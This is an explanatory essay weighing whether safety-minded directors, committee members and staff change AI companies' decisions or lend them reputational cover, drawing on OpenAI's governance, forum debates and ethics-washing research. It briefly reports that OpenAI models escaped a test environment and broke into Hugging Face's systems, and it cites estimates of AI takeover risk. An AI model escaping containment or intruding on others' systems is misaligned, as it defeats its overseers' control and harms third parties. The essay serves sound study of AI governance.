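# Do safety-minded insiders change what AI companies do, or give them cover?

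## Who the insiders are and what powers they hold

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the AI company OpenAI, appointed the researcher Paul Christiano to its board and its safety committee. The same day, Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of advanced AI to an acceptable level. Observers disagree about whether people with such views change what AI companies do or mainly make the companies look trustworthy.

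A safety-minded insider is anyone with a role in an AI company, such as a director, trustee, employee or adviser, who gives high priority to preventing serious harm from AI. These harms vary widely. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, told the Associated Press that the committee deals with the whole range of safety and security issues. Fortune (2025), which carried the interview, gave the examples of technology that an attacker could use to make weapons of mass destruction and a chatbot so badly designed that it damages people's mental health.

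### Four kinds of insider

The most senior insiders are directors and trustees. A board of directors appoints the chief executive and approves the largest decisions, and most directors work part-time. Trustees hold some power over a company from outside its board. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects some of the directors. In an ordinary company, shareholders can vote a director out. At OpenAI, only the nonprofit's board can appoint directors of the for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC, and it can also remove them, under the memorandum of understanding that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) when it restructured. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so its directors usually decide among themselves who joins and leaves the board. The terms of a trust determine how its trustees are chosen and removed.

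Safety staff are the researchers and engineers who test models, build safeguards and study how to make AI systems do what people intend. Kolter testified that OpenAI had about 200 of them in May 2026, according to the trial report *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*. They worked in several teams, including ones for guardrails and evaluations, alignment (training models to act in line with human values) and the company's "preparedness" rules on dangerous capabilities. Managers can dismiss them, and executives can break up a team, as OpenAI did with its superalignment and AGI readiness groups. Kolter said other teams had taken over some of that research.

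Employees' main protection is their scarcity. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, relayed one technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. That argument applies better to the people who build models than to those who check them. In the post discussed in the online thread *Does this imply that fewer safety people should quit leading labs*, Buck Shlegeris, who works on methods for controlling untrustworthy AI systems, described a bleaker case in which ten worried employees with little political capital work at a company in a hurry. Their one protection is that the company finds it easier to let them work than to fire them, so whatever they propose has to need few resources and cause colleagues little trouble.

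Members of advisory councils are experts who keep their main jobs elsewhere and periodically advise the company. The company usually chooses the members and the questions they consider, and it can let the council lapse without dismissing anyone.

Founders and executives may hold safety views themselves, and they can act on them without a committee because they control budgets, hiring and launch dates. A board can dismiss a chief executive, who can in turn dismiss the other executives, though a founder who holds most of the votes is hard to remove. Outsiders cannot easily tell which founders are safety-minded, since rivals on opposite sides of a lawsuit can both profess concern for safety. In the 2026 trial over Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he had helped to found, Musk presented himself as the defender of its original safety mission. Sam Altman, the chief executive, answered that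 only a for-profit structure could raise the money to develop safe and powerful AI. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) concluded that no leader in the field could easily claim to be morally better than the others.

One person can belong to several groups. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever was a co-founder of OpenAI, its chief scientist and a member of its board.

### Powers from the weakest to the strongest

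An insider's job title is a poor guide to what they can do, so it is more useful to ask which of the following powers they hold. Most of the examples come from OpenAI because its agreement with California put many of its arrangements in writing.

1. Being consulted. The company asks for an opinion and is free to ignore it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee started at this level: when OpenAI (2024) created it in May 2024, its job was to make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of its members.

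2. Seeing internal information, such as test results, incident reports and board papers. The committee's chair may now attend every meeting of the company's board and that board's committees, and receives whatever the company's directors regularly receive, plus any further material they get on safety. Christiano's role on the company's board, as an observer without a vote, also belongs at this level.

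3. Publishing a dissent. In November 2026 Christiano told Dwarkesh Patel, in the podcast episode *Paul Christiano* (2026), that the risk of AI systems taking over within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He also said that AI developers should stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect them from theft. He spoke as a private citizen and, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, noted, did not reveal where anyone at the companies stood on a pause. The public learned what one director thought and nothing about what the board had discussed.

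4. Delaying a launch until the company meets some condition, such as a further round of tests. Kolter testified at the trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quoted the testimony and added that Kolter reported no pushback.

5. Vetoing a launch. Since the restructuring in October 2025 the committee has had what the memorandum calls an effective approval right over the company's actions on safety and security. It can halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security", so the reach of the veto is uncertain.

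6. Removing the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he was back within days, after employees threatened to leave en masse. Sutskever had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". According to Fortune (2026), he testified that he later signed a letter supporting Altman's return to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

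The strongest powers belong to boards and committees rather than individuals. Christiano has one vote on the committee and one on the Foundation's board. Even a majority of the Foundation's directors would normally influence the chief executive through the company's directors, whom they appoint and can remove. The Brookings essay concedes that there may be no employee who can stop a release alone.

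A person who holds a higher power may also lack the lower ones. A committee may have a veto but lack the information to know when to use it, while a junior researcher who sees more raw test results than any director may have no vote. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit had any staff of its own for overseeing the company, even though all the committee's members are part-time. Christiano told Patel that risk assessment and governance at AI companies were probably not mature enough for the companies to notice when things began to go wrong.

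A weaker power, such as the right to information, can also have the effect of a stronger one, such as the right to delay a model. Kolter testified that on many other occasions the committee had asked for more data before its final review, and that waiting for the data had delayed the model. By contrast, the board used the greatest power on the list when it dismissed Altman, but could not sustain the decision. After the restructuring, 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with Tyler Whitmer, a critic of OpenAI's plans, described the committee in a chapter title as having teeth and raised the question of whether it would use them.

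### Influence and cover

An insider's influence is the difference between what a company did and what it would have done without the insider (the counterfactual). Suppose a company plans to release a model on 1 March, a safety researcher objects that the tests are incomplete, and the model comes out on 1 April. Suppose also that the data centre needed to run the model was not going to be ready before April, so the company would have launched on 1 April anyway. The researcher then had no influence on the date, but did influence the testing if the company spent March running the missing tests and would otherwise have skipped them.

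The comparison also depends on who would have held the role instead. If Christiano had declined, the Foundation might have found another alignment researcher, and the difference he makes would then be small. It might equally have chosen a business leader. Two other recent additions to the board, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are OpenAI customers, and Christiano's influence could be large compared with that of a third such appointee. The same holds for employees. The Brookings essay points out that other people, often with similar ideas, replace those who resign. A safety team's influence can even be unwelcome, because building a good filter may lead a company to launch a product it would otherwise have held back.

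Cover is the trust or leniency that a company gains from an insider's presence beyond what its conduct warrants, whether or not the company intends it. If an insider makes a company safer and their presence improves its reputation by a matching amount, they provide no cover, because the company has earned the added trust.

Press reports disagreed about whether Christiano's appointment showed that OpenAI was taking safety seriously. On the French technology site Clubic, Rahmoune (2026), in *OpenAI : un chercheur catastrophiste sur l'avenir de l'IA rejoint le conseil d'administration*, presented it as proof that the company was starting to do so. Two days later, Begeek's *Paul Christiano rejoint OpenAI en pleine crise sur la sécurité* (2026) called it a very political signal, and not a reassuring one. The appointment may have justified some extra trust, since a company indifferent to safety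 would have less reason to put a critic on a committee that can halt releases. But Rahmoune wrote one day after the announcement, when Christiano had no record on the board to judge. Press reports can also credit an insider with more power than the role carries. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) said Christiano was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, so readers would naturally have assumed he had a vote on each.

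One person can both influence a company and give it cover, because influence affects the company's decisions while cover affects what outsiders believe about it. An adviser might persuade a company to fix one dangerous flaw while regulators, seeing the adviser's name on the website, ask fewer questions about ten others. A participant in *Do you think it would be better if no one who worked*, an online discussion about safety work at the large AI companies, argued that even a purely ceremonial role may be worth taking because it gives safety researchers access to what is going on there. Insiders can try to limit the cover they provide. Christiano wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. Readers of the news coverage may or may not have taken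 that advice.

### What outsiders can see

Insiders' influence would be hard to measure even if AI companies were open, which they are not. The public may hear at once about a researcher who resigns after failing to persuade a manager to fix a flaw, but sees only an uneventful launch when the researcher succeeds. Fortune (2024) reported that Jan Leike, a leader of OpenAI's safety research, left in May 2024 and accused the company of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products". A history of insiders based on news stories will therefore include too many defeats.

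Kolter revealed in court testimony that OpenAI's committee had formally requested two delays. Outsiders still lack details of when and why the committee acted. They know even less about its part in a serious failure that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which the company's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes.

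Some defeats also stay hidden. Shlegeris wrote that he had talked to many people who left leading AI companies because they thought the companies weren't cautious enough, and that most had not directly criticised their former employers. Others in the same discussion disputed this. One counted around six people who had publicly attacked OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left, while another thought that only one or two safety staff at any leading company had quit in protest at its safety policies. These are personal impressions, and they differ partly because people leave for mixed reasons, but they show that counting public resignations doesn't measure how often insiders win or lose arguments. Company announcements also distort the picture, because companies publicise appointments far more readily than the disagreements that follow.

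### Where observers disagree

Some observers think safety-minded insiders change decisions by contributing expertise and objections that nobody else in the discussion would. Others think these insiders mainly provide cover, while commercial pressure determines what the company builds and when it launches. A third group thinks the effect depends on the powers the insiders have. Where those powers are weak, this group expects cooptation, in which an organisation takes in its critics to reduce the threat they pose.

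Those who think safety-minded insiders change what AI companies do and those who think they give the companies cover disagree on four questions of fact. The first is whether an insider can use a formal power, such as a veto, when investors, executives and most of the staff want the opposite. The second is whether objections from employees without formal power change launches at all. The third is whether dissenters keep their jobs and their access to information after objecting. The fourth is whether regulators, journalists, customers and prospective employees trust a company more because of the insiders it appoints. If they do not, the insiders provide no cover, even if they change little.

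## The case that insiders change decisions

The people who make this case mostly accept that AI companies are in a hurry, and that a few worried employees or directors cannot reverse a company's strategy. They argue that insiders can still improve some of the many decisions a company makes along the way. Their reasoning, which comes from several writers, has four premises:

1. Some decisions that matter for safety are close, so one more informed person on the side of caution can change the result.
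2. Insiders learn about these decisions earlier and in more detail than outsiders, while there is still time to affect them.
3. Many protective measures are cheap enough for a small group to get them adopted, even at a company that cares little about them.
4. If a safety-minded person turns down a role, someone less concerned will usually take it.

If all four premises are true, companies make some decisions more safely when safety-minded people take these roles than when they refuse them. An insider might sway a decision that colleagues disagree about, or do something useful that nobody opposes but nobody else would have done. Unopposed work doesn't depend on a decision being close, so part of the case would hold even if premise 1 were false.

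### How often decisions are close

An insider's vote is more likely to matter when a decision is close, but outsiders cannot count how many of an AI company's decisions are close. Suppose a launch needs a majority on a five-member committee, and a new member is sure to vote for a delay. That vote decides the outcome only if the other four split evenly. If the four vote independently and each is equally likely to vote either way, they will split evenly 37.5% of the time. If each instead has a 90% chance of voting to launch, they will split evenly about 5% of the time.

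The example leaves out persuasion, which can matter more than votes. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of models, told Robert Wiblin in 2025 that senior people in large organisations delegate, and that those who decide are busy and listen to advisers. He said disputes move up until they reach someone with the authority to end them. An adviser without a vote can therefore settle some questions before they reach a committee.

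Public examples are scarce. *What should you do next?*, a 2026 page from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, credits OpenAI employees who raised concerns about the company's political activities, publicly and privately, with getting it to respond with clarifications and commitments. The page does not establish what OpenAI would have done if the employees had not spoken up, and clarifying a political position is a much smaller sacrifice than holding back a model.

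The cost of caution to the company probably determines which decisions are close. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character, is sympathetic to working inside AI companies. But in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he was wary of any account of his impact that relied on the company accepting a significant commercial loss. Premise 1 is therefore most plausible for decisions where caution costs the company fairly little.

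### What insiders know before outsiders

Shlegeris, who works at the research nonprofit Redwood Research, tried to quantify the information advantage in a 2026 post, *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* He imagined choosing between all the private information from a job at a leading AI company and a crystal ball showing everything he would know *n* months later without the job. Counting only information that could help AI go well, he estimated that he would value the two equally at 2.5 months.

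To reach it, he considered three kinds of information. Employees know much more than outsiders about how companies train models to behave well and what goes wrong when they try, which he thought was the most valuable part of the advantage. They also hear about new capabilities early. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, although competition has since pushed companies to release models sooner. Shlegeris gave the least weight to secret algorithms, most of which he thought had little bearing on safety.

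The final number is a guess informed by these comparisons. Shlegeris said it was similar to the median view of the company staff he had asked, but he had not done a proper survey. The number also estimates his own gap. He talks to company researchers all the time and hears industry rumours, so the gap would be wider for a typical regulator or journalist.

Even a short lead can be decisive if the company makes its choice within that time. An outsider who sees test results after a launch may learn as much from them as an employee did, but can no longer affect the launch. Shlegeris expected the lead to shrink at first, then perhaps grow if one company used its own AI systems to speed up research and felt less pressure to release them. Two months would then cover far more progress, and the public might hear about some decisions only after they were irreversible.

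Employees don't see everything either, because companies keep some information within particular teams and staff may know little about competitors. Shlegeris still thought that being a technical employee closed more than half of the gap in knowledge between an outsider like him and the chief executive. Insiders can also learn how their colleagues react to evidence of danger and who makes good decisions under pressure, which helps them decide whom to persuade. Premise 2 is the best supported of the four, though knowing about a decision does not give insiders the power to change it.

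### Ten people at a careless company

Shlegeris argued for premise 3 in *Ten people on the inside* (January 2025), which is the source of the earlier example of ten worried employees. Their company occasionally talks about AI risk but doesn't take seriously the possibility that its own models might work against it.

Shlegeris calls the company a "do-ocracy", in which people who want something done are fairly free to do it, so the ten can act without first winning a formal argument. But he sometimes imagines them having only 3% of the company's computing power, and the company will reverse anything that makes someone else's work harder. Their measures therefore have to use little computing power and create little work for others. The ten can build something as complicated as they like if only their own team has to deal with the complications.

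Shlegeris thought that ten thoughtful people could substantially reduce the risk from such a company. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, explained the reasoning in *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The first few people can take the easiest opportunities, which may improve safety a lot even if the company remains far from ideal, and each further person adds less. Shlegeris accepted this and said his argument did not apply to Anthropic, where many people would already try to put reasonable safety measures in place. He usually advises people against leaving a company that has very few safety staff.

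Several people who replied to Shlegeris's post thought he had overestimated what the ten would have to work with. One critic, drawing partly on experience at Google, said that almost every useful measure disturbs other people's work, since even finding out what another team is doing takes up its time. The critic also disputed the 3% share of computing power. Ten people would be 1% of a thousand researchers, and one of Shlegeris's supporters had argued for a larger share because managers would see that some of their work was reasonable. The critic suggested 0.3%, since the company would presumably value the group's work less than other research.

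OpenAI's record gives some support to the critics. The company publicly promised its superalignment team 20% of its computing power, and members of the team reportedly left without receiving it. A careless company would have even less reason to be generous. Other replies suggested that a company might stop hiring people who worry about misalignment, or move its most sensitive projects to a small trusted group. The critic also thought that ten safety researchers picked at random would probably achieve little, and the supporter agreed that some of them would need unusual political skill.

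The best answer to these objections is that a small group can achieve a lot with few resources if the company is leaving useful things undone. Nanda told Wiblin that he used to doubt how much a safety team could add, because he assumed a company would already be doing anything that made money and wouldn't allow anything that didn't. He now considers this badly wrong. Companies rarely employ anyone to search the whole organisation for missed opportunities, and most machine-learning staff concentrate on problems they can already see. Many safety measures have no opponents but would happen very late, or not at all, without a safety team. Managers also find it easier to accept code that is already written than to commit their own staff to a project. Even the critic who proposed 0.3% thought a team could do useful safety work with that much computing power.

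Nanda's answer is persuasive for a company like Google DeepMind, where senior safety staff can take a junior researcher's work to the rest of the organisation, but less so for the company Shlegeris imagined. Nanda thought that many people would have little impact at companies less interested in safety. He made an exception for people who are experienced at getting things done in organisations, think independently and can work comfortably with people they disagree with.

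Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, argued in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025) that safety measures can make a company much safer with very little loss of competitiveness. His wife is Anthropic's president, which gives him a large financial stake in the company, and his evidence comes largely from a company whose leaders want such measures. Measures that barely reduce competitiveness are easiest to introduce where managers are already sympathetic, but those companies also tend to have more safety staff, so one more person makes less difference there.

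### Who would take the role instead

The replaceability argument is the claim that someone less concerned would fill the role. In an interview, Karnofsky applied it to the whole industry. He expected that if everyone who thinks AI is extremely dangerous stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly, because plenty of others want to win the race and would take the investment and much of the talent. He would welcome the slowdown but thought the overall result would be worse.

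In this thought experiment, everyone leaves at once. If only one researcher declines a job on a safety team, the job may go to another worried researcher, since such teams attract people who already care about the problem. Safety-minded staff could therefore have a lot of influence as a group even if each of them has little. Premise 4 is more plausible for a board seat such as Christiano's, which might otherwise have gone to a business leader.

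People also use replaceability to justify taking harmful jobs, arguing that somebody else would do the work anyway. 80,000 Hours finds this unconvincing in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially revised in August 2024). A job offer is some evidence that the person will do the work better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and rapid hiring also suggest that the companies are short of talent, so each recruit adds to the total work done. The same shortage strengthens the case for taking a safety job, because the post might otherwise stay empty.

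Someone who joins an AI company also gives up whatever they would have done elsewhere. In a discussion of *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, one critic argued that encouraging ethically motivated people to join companies had weakened academia as an independent critic and a source of advice to governments. A reply to Christiano's statement on joining OpenAI's board proposed instead that some thoughtful people give up speaking freely in public to advise powerful organisations from within, while others stay independent.

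How much an insider adds also depends on where the company is heading. Carlsmith wrote that, to a first approximation, a new employee strengthens whatever the institution is already doing. Someone who joins a harmful company should therefore expect to add to the harm unless their own work does enough to counteract it. He thought some safety researchers he knew were doing such work. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an Effective Altruism Forum post opposed to working at these companies, argues that one more researcher would probably not improve the odds much, even if they resisted the company's incentives.

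### What 80,000 Hours advises

The 80,000 Hours guide's verdict on joining an AI company is "it's complicated", based partly on three surveys of people the organisation regards as experts. It favours jobs in safety research, information security and some areas of governance, including designing company rules for releasing models. It advises people to avoid jobs that mainly make a company more successful or its models more powerful, unless they have great confidence in the company's leadership and structure.

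80,000 Hours says that hoping to influence a company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to take a job there. It treats such influence as a bonus for people who expect to do good in other ways. It adds that internal complaints and resignations will probably make no difference in many cases and could backfire. The guide therefore supports the claim that insiders do useful work more strongly than the claim that they change executives' decisions.

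Several of the organisation's warnings concern how the job can affect the employee. Colleagues may gradually persuade a new recruit to take the risks less seriously, for social reasons rather than good ones. High pay, with rewards for staying longer, can keep people in a job after they think they should leave. The organisation has also heard of companies steering applicants for risk-reducing jobs towards other roles. It recommends keeping friends and savings outside the company and being ready to quit.

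Todd added in *Your Biggest Lever* that people should be suspicious when they conclude that the most ethical job they can get is at a famous, fast-growing company that pays well. He suggested that they write down in advance which events would make them act, and tell friends who would hold them to it.

### Colleagues, records and crises

Some supporters think insiders matter even when they have no particular decision to influence. Researchers who build more powerful models may take the dangers more seriously if they have lunch every day with someone who is worried about those dangers. Colleagues could also make that person less worried. Nanda told Wiblin that he found it hard to keep a very different outlook from the people around him, and at most companies the worried employees are in the minority. 80,000 Hours also warns that someone who argues badly for caution can leave colleagues less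 convinced than before.

Insiders can also put their concerns in writing. Courts, regulators or a later board might use that record even if managers ignored it at the time. It helps establish who knew what, and the prospect of disclosure may make executives more careful. But the record cannot undo the original decision, and it stays private unless someone compels its release or takes the risk of whistleblowing.

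The last argument is that a company's internal politics can change suddenly, and insiders can act faster than people who still have to be hired. Christiano wrote that he hoped to offer OpenAI expertise and assistance "in a critical moment". An insider who usually has little influence might have a great deal in the week after a serious accident, when executives want advice from someone who understands both the danger and the company.

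That only works if the insider stays. Todd observed in *Your Biggest Lever* that people who disagree with a company's mission tend to last only a couple of years, and that almost everyone at OpenAI who was especially concerned about safety had left. Those who stay may have moderated their views to make the job bearable, or the company may have moved its most dangerous work to a team they cannot see.

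## The case that insiders provide cover

People who hold this view can grant that safety-minded insiders are sincere, capable and sometimes useful. They argue that a company gains more from having such people than it gives up by changing its decisions, so the public trusts it more than it should. This could happen in five ways. Respected people vouch for the company by joining it, and their presence attracts other talented staff. The company cites its internal oversight when it argues against regulation. People with ties to the company stop criticising it in public, and their own judgement drifts towards the company's.

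### Vouching for the company

In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Remmelt (2024) gave four reasons against doing such research at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Remmelt argued that safety researchers cannot keep up with systems that grow so quickly, that their findings also help to build better products, and that competition pushes the companies towards commercial work. The fourth reason was what Remmelt called safety-washing, in which visible safety work makes a company look responsible to recruits, politicians and customers.

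Owen Cotton-Barratt disagreed in the comments, arguing that futility and competitive pressure might make safety work less valuable but could hardly make it harmful. Remmelt replied that perceived safety differs from actual safety, and that outsiders will restrict a company only if they think its systems are unsafe. In Remmelt's view, if nobody can make such general systems safe while they grow at this pace, a safety team mainly makes them look safer, which weakens the pressure for restrictions that would work.

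Cotton-Barratt accepted the argument's logic but doubted its premises. He thought imperfect methods of control might last long enough for AI systems to do crucial safety research. He also doubted that investors and regulators could tell a strong safety team from a weak one. If they can't, a good researcher who stays away barely damages the company's image. Remmelt called this a fair argument. Cotton-Barratt added that staff who monitor models for dangerous abilities could make outsiders more worried. Remmelt thought a whole team doing this would also be great marketing, since it advertises how powerful the models might become.

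Cotton-Barratt's point about what outsiders can see applies well to little-known researchers, but less well to famous scientists, directors and outside backers such as Open Philanthropy, which made a grant to OpenAI in 2017, because outsiders recognise those names. Prominent insiders can add a disclaimer, as Christiano did. When Carlsmith announced his move to Anthropic, he likewise acknowledged that safety-focused people who join AI companies may signal more endorsement than they intend.

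### Attracting talent

A respected name can also reassure people who are deciding where to work. On LessWrong, a reader asked Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours whether the benefit of having safety-minded people inside AI companies outweighed the "halo effect" of recommending jobs there. 80,000 Hours has a reputation for helping people do good, so its recommendations might improve the companies' reputations too.

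Hilton had already told Remmelt that 80,000 Hours disagreed with the post and thought even non-safety jobs at these companies could be the best step for some readers. Conor Barnes, who runs the 80,000 Hours job board, added that the company descriptions had linked to its guide on such jobs until someone accidentally removed the links. Barnes restored them and dropped one of the jobs Remmelt had objected to.

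In July 2024, Raemon argued in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* that OpenAI had forfeited the benefit of the doubt. The reasons included OpenAI's failure to give its superalignment team the computing power it had promised, and its agreements forbidding former staff to criticise it. Raemon accepted that some people might do good there, but thought they would need unusual skill and a clear plan, which a public job board could not select for.

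Barnes replied that a listing was not an endorsement. 80,000 Hours had lost confidence in OpenAI's priorities and now listed only its information-security and direct safety jobs. Security staff would still do useful work at a reckless company by protecting its models from theft. Raemon pressed Barnes on how 80,000 Hours would recognise a job that was about safety in name only, and estimated a 60% chance that one advertised alignment post was mostly about making models more capable. Barnes trusted the team's description more, but said that if a team didn't publish relevant safety research within about a year, that would count against listing its jobs.

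Another participant, Elizabeth, asked who would benefit from the listing, since anyone able to do valuable safety work at OpenAI would already have heard of the company. She argued that the advertisement would mostly sway undecided people, through the halo effect. Cotton-Barratt, who had defended safety work at the companies, agreed that many readers would take a listing as an endorsement whatever the disclaimer said. He added that he would be surprised, and would shift his view, if a survey found that fewer than 10% of visitors did so. Barnes conceded that implied endorsement "could be a problem" and rewrote the disclaimers, but kept the jobs listed.

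In July 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) announced that the board would stop listing senior and mid-career jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. About 88% of the board's users had been clicking only or mostly on jobs relevant to advanced AI, so any halo effect from its AI listings reaches an audience already interested in such work.

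Supporters of working inside respond with the replaceability argument. One LessWrong commenter added that the safety-washing would continue without safety-minded staff, "just marginally less effectively". Remmelt answered that this treats the choice as an individual one, and that if 80,000 Hours and similar organisations all withdrew their recommendations and explained why, a whole community might start trying to restrict the companies. That is possible, but it depends on coordination, and Remmelt had tried and failed to persuade 80,000 Hours.

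### Citing internal oversight against regulation

Before most people had heard of OpenAI, scholars were making a similar argument about "ethics washing", the use of ethical language or institutions to reduce scrutiny and avoid binding rules. *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (The Intercept, 2019) is a first-hand account by Rodrigo Ochigame, who spent 14 months as a graduate researcher in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab. It distinguishes three possibilities for a controversial technology: voluntary principles, mild laws that require technical adjustments, and laws that restrict or ban its use. Technology companies tended to support voluntary principles or mild laws, and talk of "ethical AI" helped them argue that nothing stricter was needed.

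Ochigame's main example was the Partnership on AI, which five large technology companies founded in 2016 and which universities and charities also joined. In 2018 its staff drafted a statement on a California law that expanded the use of algorithms in deciding whether to jail people before trial. The draft set out requirements for using these algorithms responsibly, but Ochigame and three colleagues opposed using them at all. One colleague wrote that the nonprofit members had no power in the Partnership and ended up "serving a legitimating function". After criticism, the staff added that many experts thought nobody should be detained on a score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame considered this an easy concession, since none of the major member companies sold these tools. Ochigame's group urged the Media Lab's director, Joichi Ito, to withdraw the lab from the Partnership, but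 it remained a member.

The critics in this case had a little influence, because the text changed, but they still lent the Partnership their institution's name. The account comes from one participant, and Green (2021) reported in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* that it divided the field. Some readers thought it ignored the scholars and activists who were using ethics to resist harmful technology, while others, including the scholar Safiya Noble, endorsed it. The account has some independent support from the human rights group Access Now, which resigned from the Partnership in 2020 and said it had not found that the body changed its member companies' attitudes.

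Green explained how tech ethics came to reduce scrutiny. Companies adopted some of their critics' language but treated questions about power and profit as technical problems, such as bias in an algorithm, that their own engineers could fix. Because the principles were vague and the ethics boards could not veto projects, a company could call itself ethical without changing much.

Elettra Bietti (2021), then at Harvard Law School, argued in the special issue *Technology Ethics in Action* that managers set an internal ethics programme's mandate, pay for it and make the final decision. Ethics staff can therefore improve a product within the existing business model but can hardly challenge the model itself. IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition in June 2020, which Bietti attributed to political pressure after the death of George Floyd rather than to the company's ethics process.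 She also thought that Facebook's Oversight Board, whose outside experts rule on disputed posts, would help shield the company from courts and legislators while leaving its news-feed algorithms unchanged.

On the other side, 80,000 Hours argues that insiders can help a company lobby for useful rules. It had the impression that AI companies were instrumental in securing the 2023 US executive order on AI, which the next president revoked. It also thinks Anthropic's 2023 policy on scaling up its models safely influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones. These examples show that safety work inside companies can spread, but they don't refute Ochigame's expectation that companies would favour voluntary policies and mild rules. A company supporting a law that was likely to cost it a lot of money would be better evidence against that view.

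The ethics-washing literature also deals mostly with advisers and staff who had no formal power. Bietti's argument about who makes the final decision applies less directly to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release.

### Falling silent

Some critics stay quiet because of contracts they signed. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it or reveal that the agreements existed. So Raemon concluded that the silence of the first group of alignment researchers to leave was weak evidence that they had no complaints. Employers can also restrict current staff. Bietti noted that Apple had barred its in-house philosopher, Joshua Cohen, from making public appearances.

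Money and politeness can have the same effect without a contract. Ochigame watched Ito raise moral concerns with technology executives in a friendly way while asking them for funding. Organisations that send people to a company face a milder version of the problem. In the job-board discussion, Oliver Habryka suggested telling applicants that working at OpenAI was like joining a large tobacco company to reduce the harm it does. Cotton-Barratt was willing to use the comparison but preferred gentler wording, partly because he thought courtesy stopped disputes from escalating. Habryka replied that 80,000 Hours was a kind of rating agency and had to be able to publish bad ratings.

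Defenders of insiders answer that an employee who is quiet in public may be arguing in private, and can blow the whistle if the company does something flagrantly reckless. Joe Rogero gave three reasons to doubt the whistleblowing plan in *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab* (2025), first published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Companies will probably share the most sensitive information only with senior staff. A whistleblower usually gets only one chance, because the company will then keep them away from important work. There may also never be a single event that convinces outsiders, so a cautious employee could wait too long.

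Remmelt said that if employees exposed bad practices, it would restore some hope that safety researchers at the companies did more good than harm. Christiano publicly estimated takeover risk in November 2026 while he was a director of the OpenAI Foundation, which shows that a serving insider can at least speak bluntly about the industry.

### Drifting towards the company's view

Outsiders may keep treating an insider as an independent judge even after years at the company have changed how that person thinks. Rogero, who always advises engineers against taking these jobs, worried that safety researchers' own work would enable or excuse further scaling. Rogero was less worried that managers would order them to make models more powerful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, helped control models but also made chatbots marketable.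 Tests for dangerous abilities can likewise give engineers a score to improve.

Rogero argued that to steer a company, an insider would have to gain influence in an organisation committed to rapid progress, avoid adopting its outlook, push it against its financial interests and survive the backlash. Rogero thought safety-focused people had already tried this and lost, and recommended policy work or research at independent organisations instead. Raemon added that safety-washed jobs could give researchers a distorted idea of what AI safety is and make them worse at it.

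Rogero's conclusion depends heavily on the view that no leading company is on track to solve the hard problems and that one more researcher would barely change the odds. Someone who thought the companies had a reasonable chance could accept every warning about drift and still take the job. Insiders who change their minds may also be responding to better evidence, since they see how safeguards perform. 80,000 Hours thinks they are unlikely to reverse their views completely, because the leading companies are at least somewhat concerned about the risks. The LessWrong commenter who defended these jobs argued that insiders can also persuade their colleagues, who would find a worried engineer harder to dismiss than someone whose whole job is safety.

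### Dependence on investors and suppliers

Even an insider whose views never change works for a company that needs a great deal of money. Remmelt described managers constantly looking for investment or profitable products to cover salaries and computing costs. DeepMind lost $649 million in 2019, and Google covered the loss. Remmelt thought this kind of pressure explained why DeepMind had let Google buy it in 2014. The 2019 loss came after the sale, so it can't show why the sale happened, but it does show how much DeepMind later depended on Google.

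This dependence matters even if investors and computing suppliers don't oppose safety. They provide the money and computing capacity to train the next model because they expect it to earn money. If a company holds back while its rivals continue, they can move both to the rivals. Executives who agree with their safety staff may still conclude that they can't follow the staff's advice for long.

Green cited a study of ethics staff in Silicon Valley who felt that "market success trumps ethics" and looked for improvements their companies could make but had not yet made. Nanda and Shlegeris recommend that safety staff do much the same. The two sides therefore largely agree about which measures insiders can win, but disagree about whether those measures reduce the danger enough to justify the trust that companies gain from them.

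Investors also have reasons to want some caution. Green noted that Alphabet and Microsoft had warned in filings to the US financial regulator that products people considered unethical could damage their reputations and finances. Insiders have more freedom to act when they can show that a risky launch would drive away customers or provoke regulators.

### Good faith and mass departures

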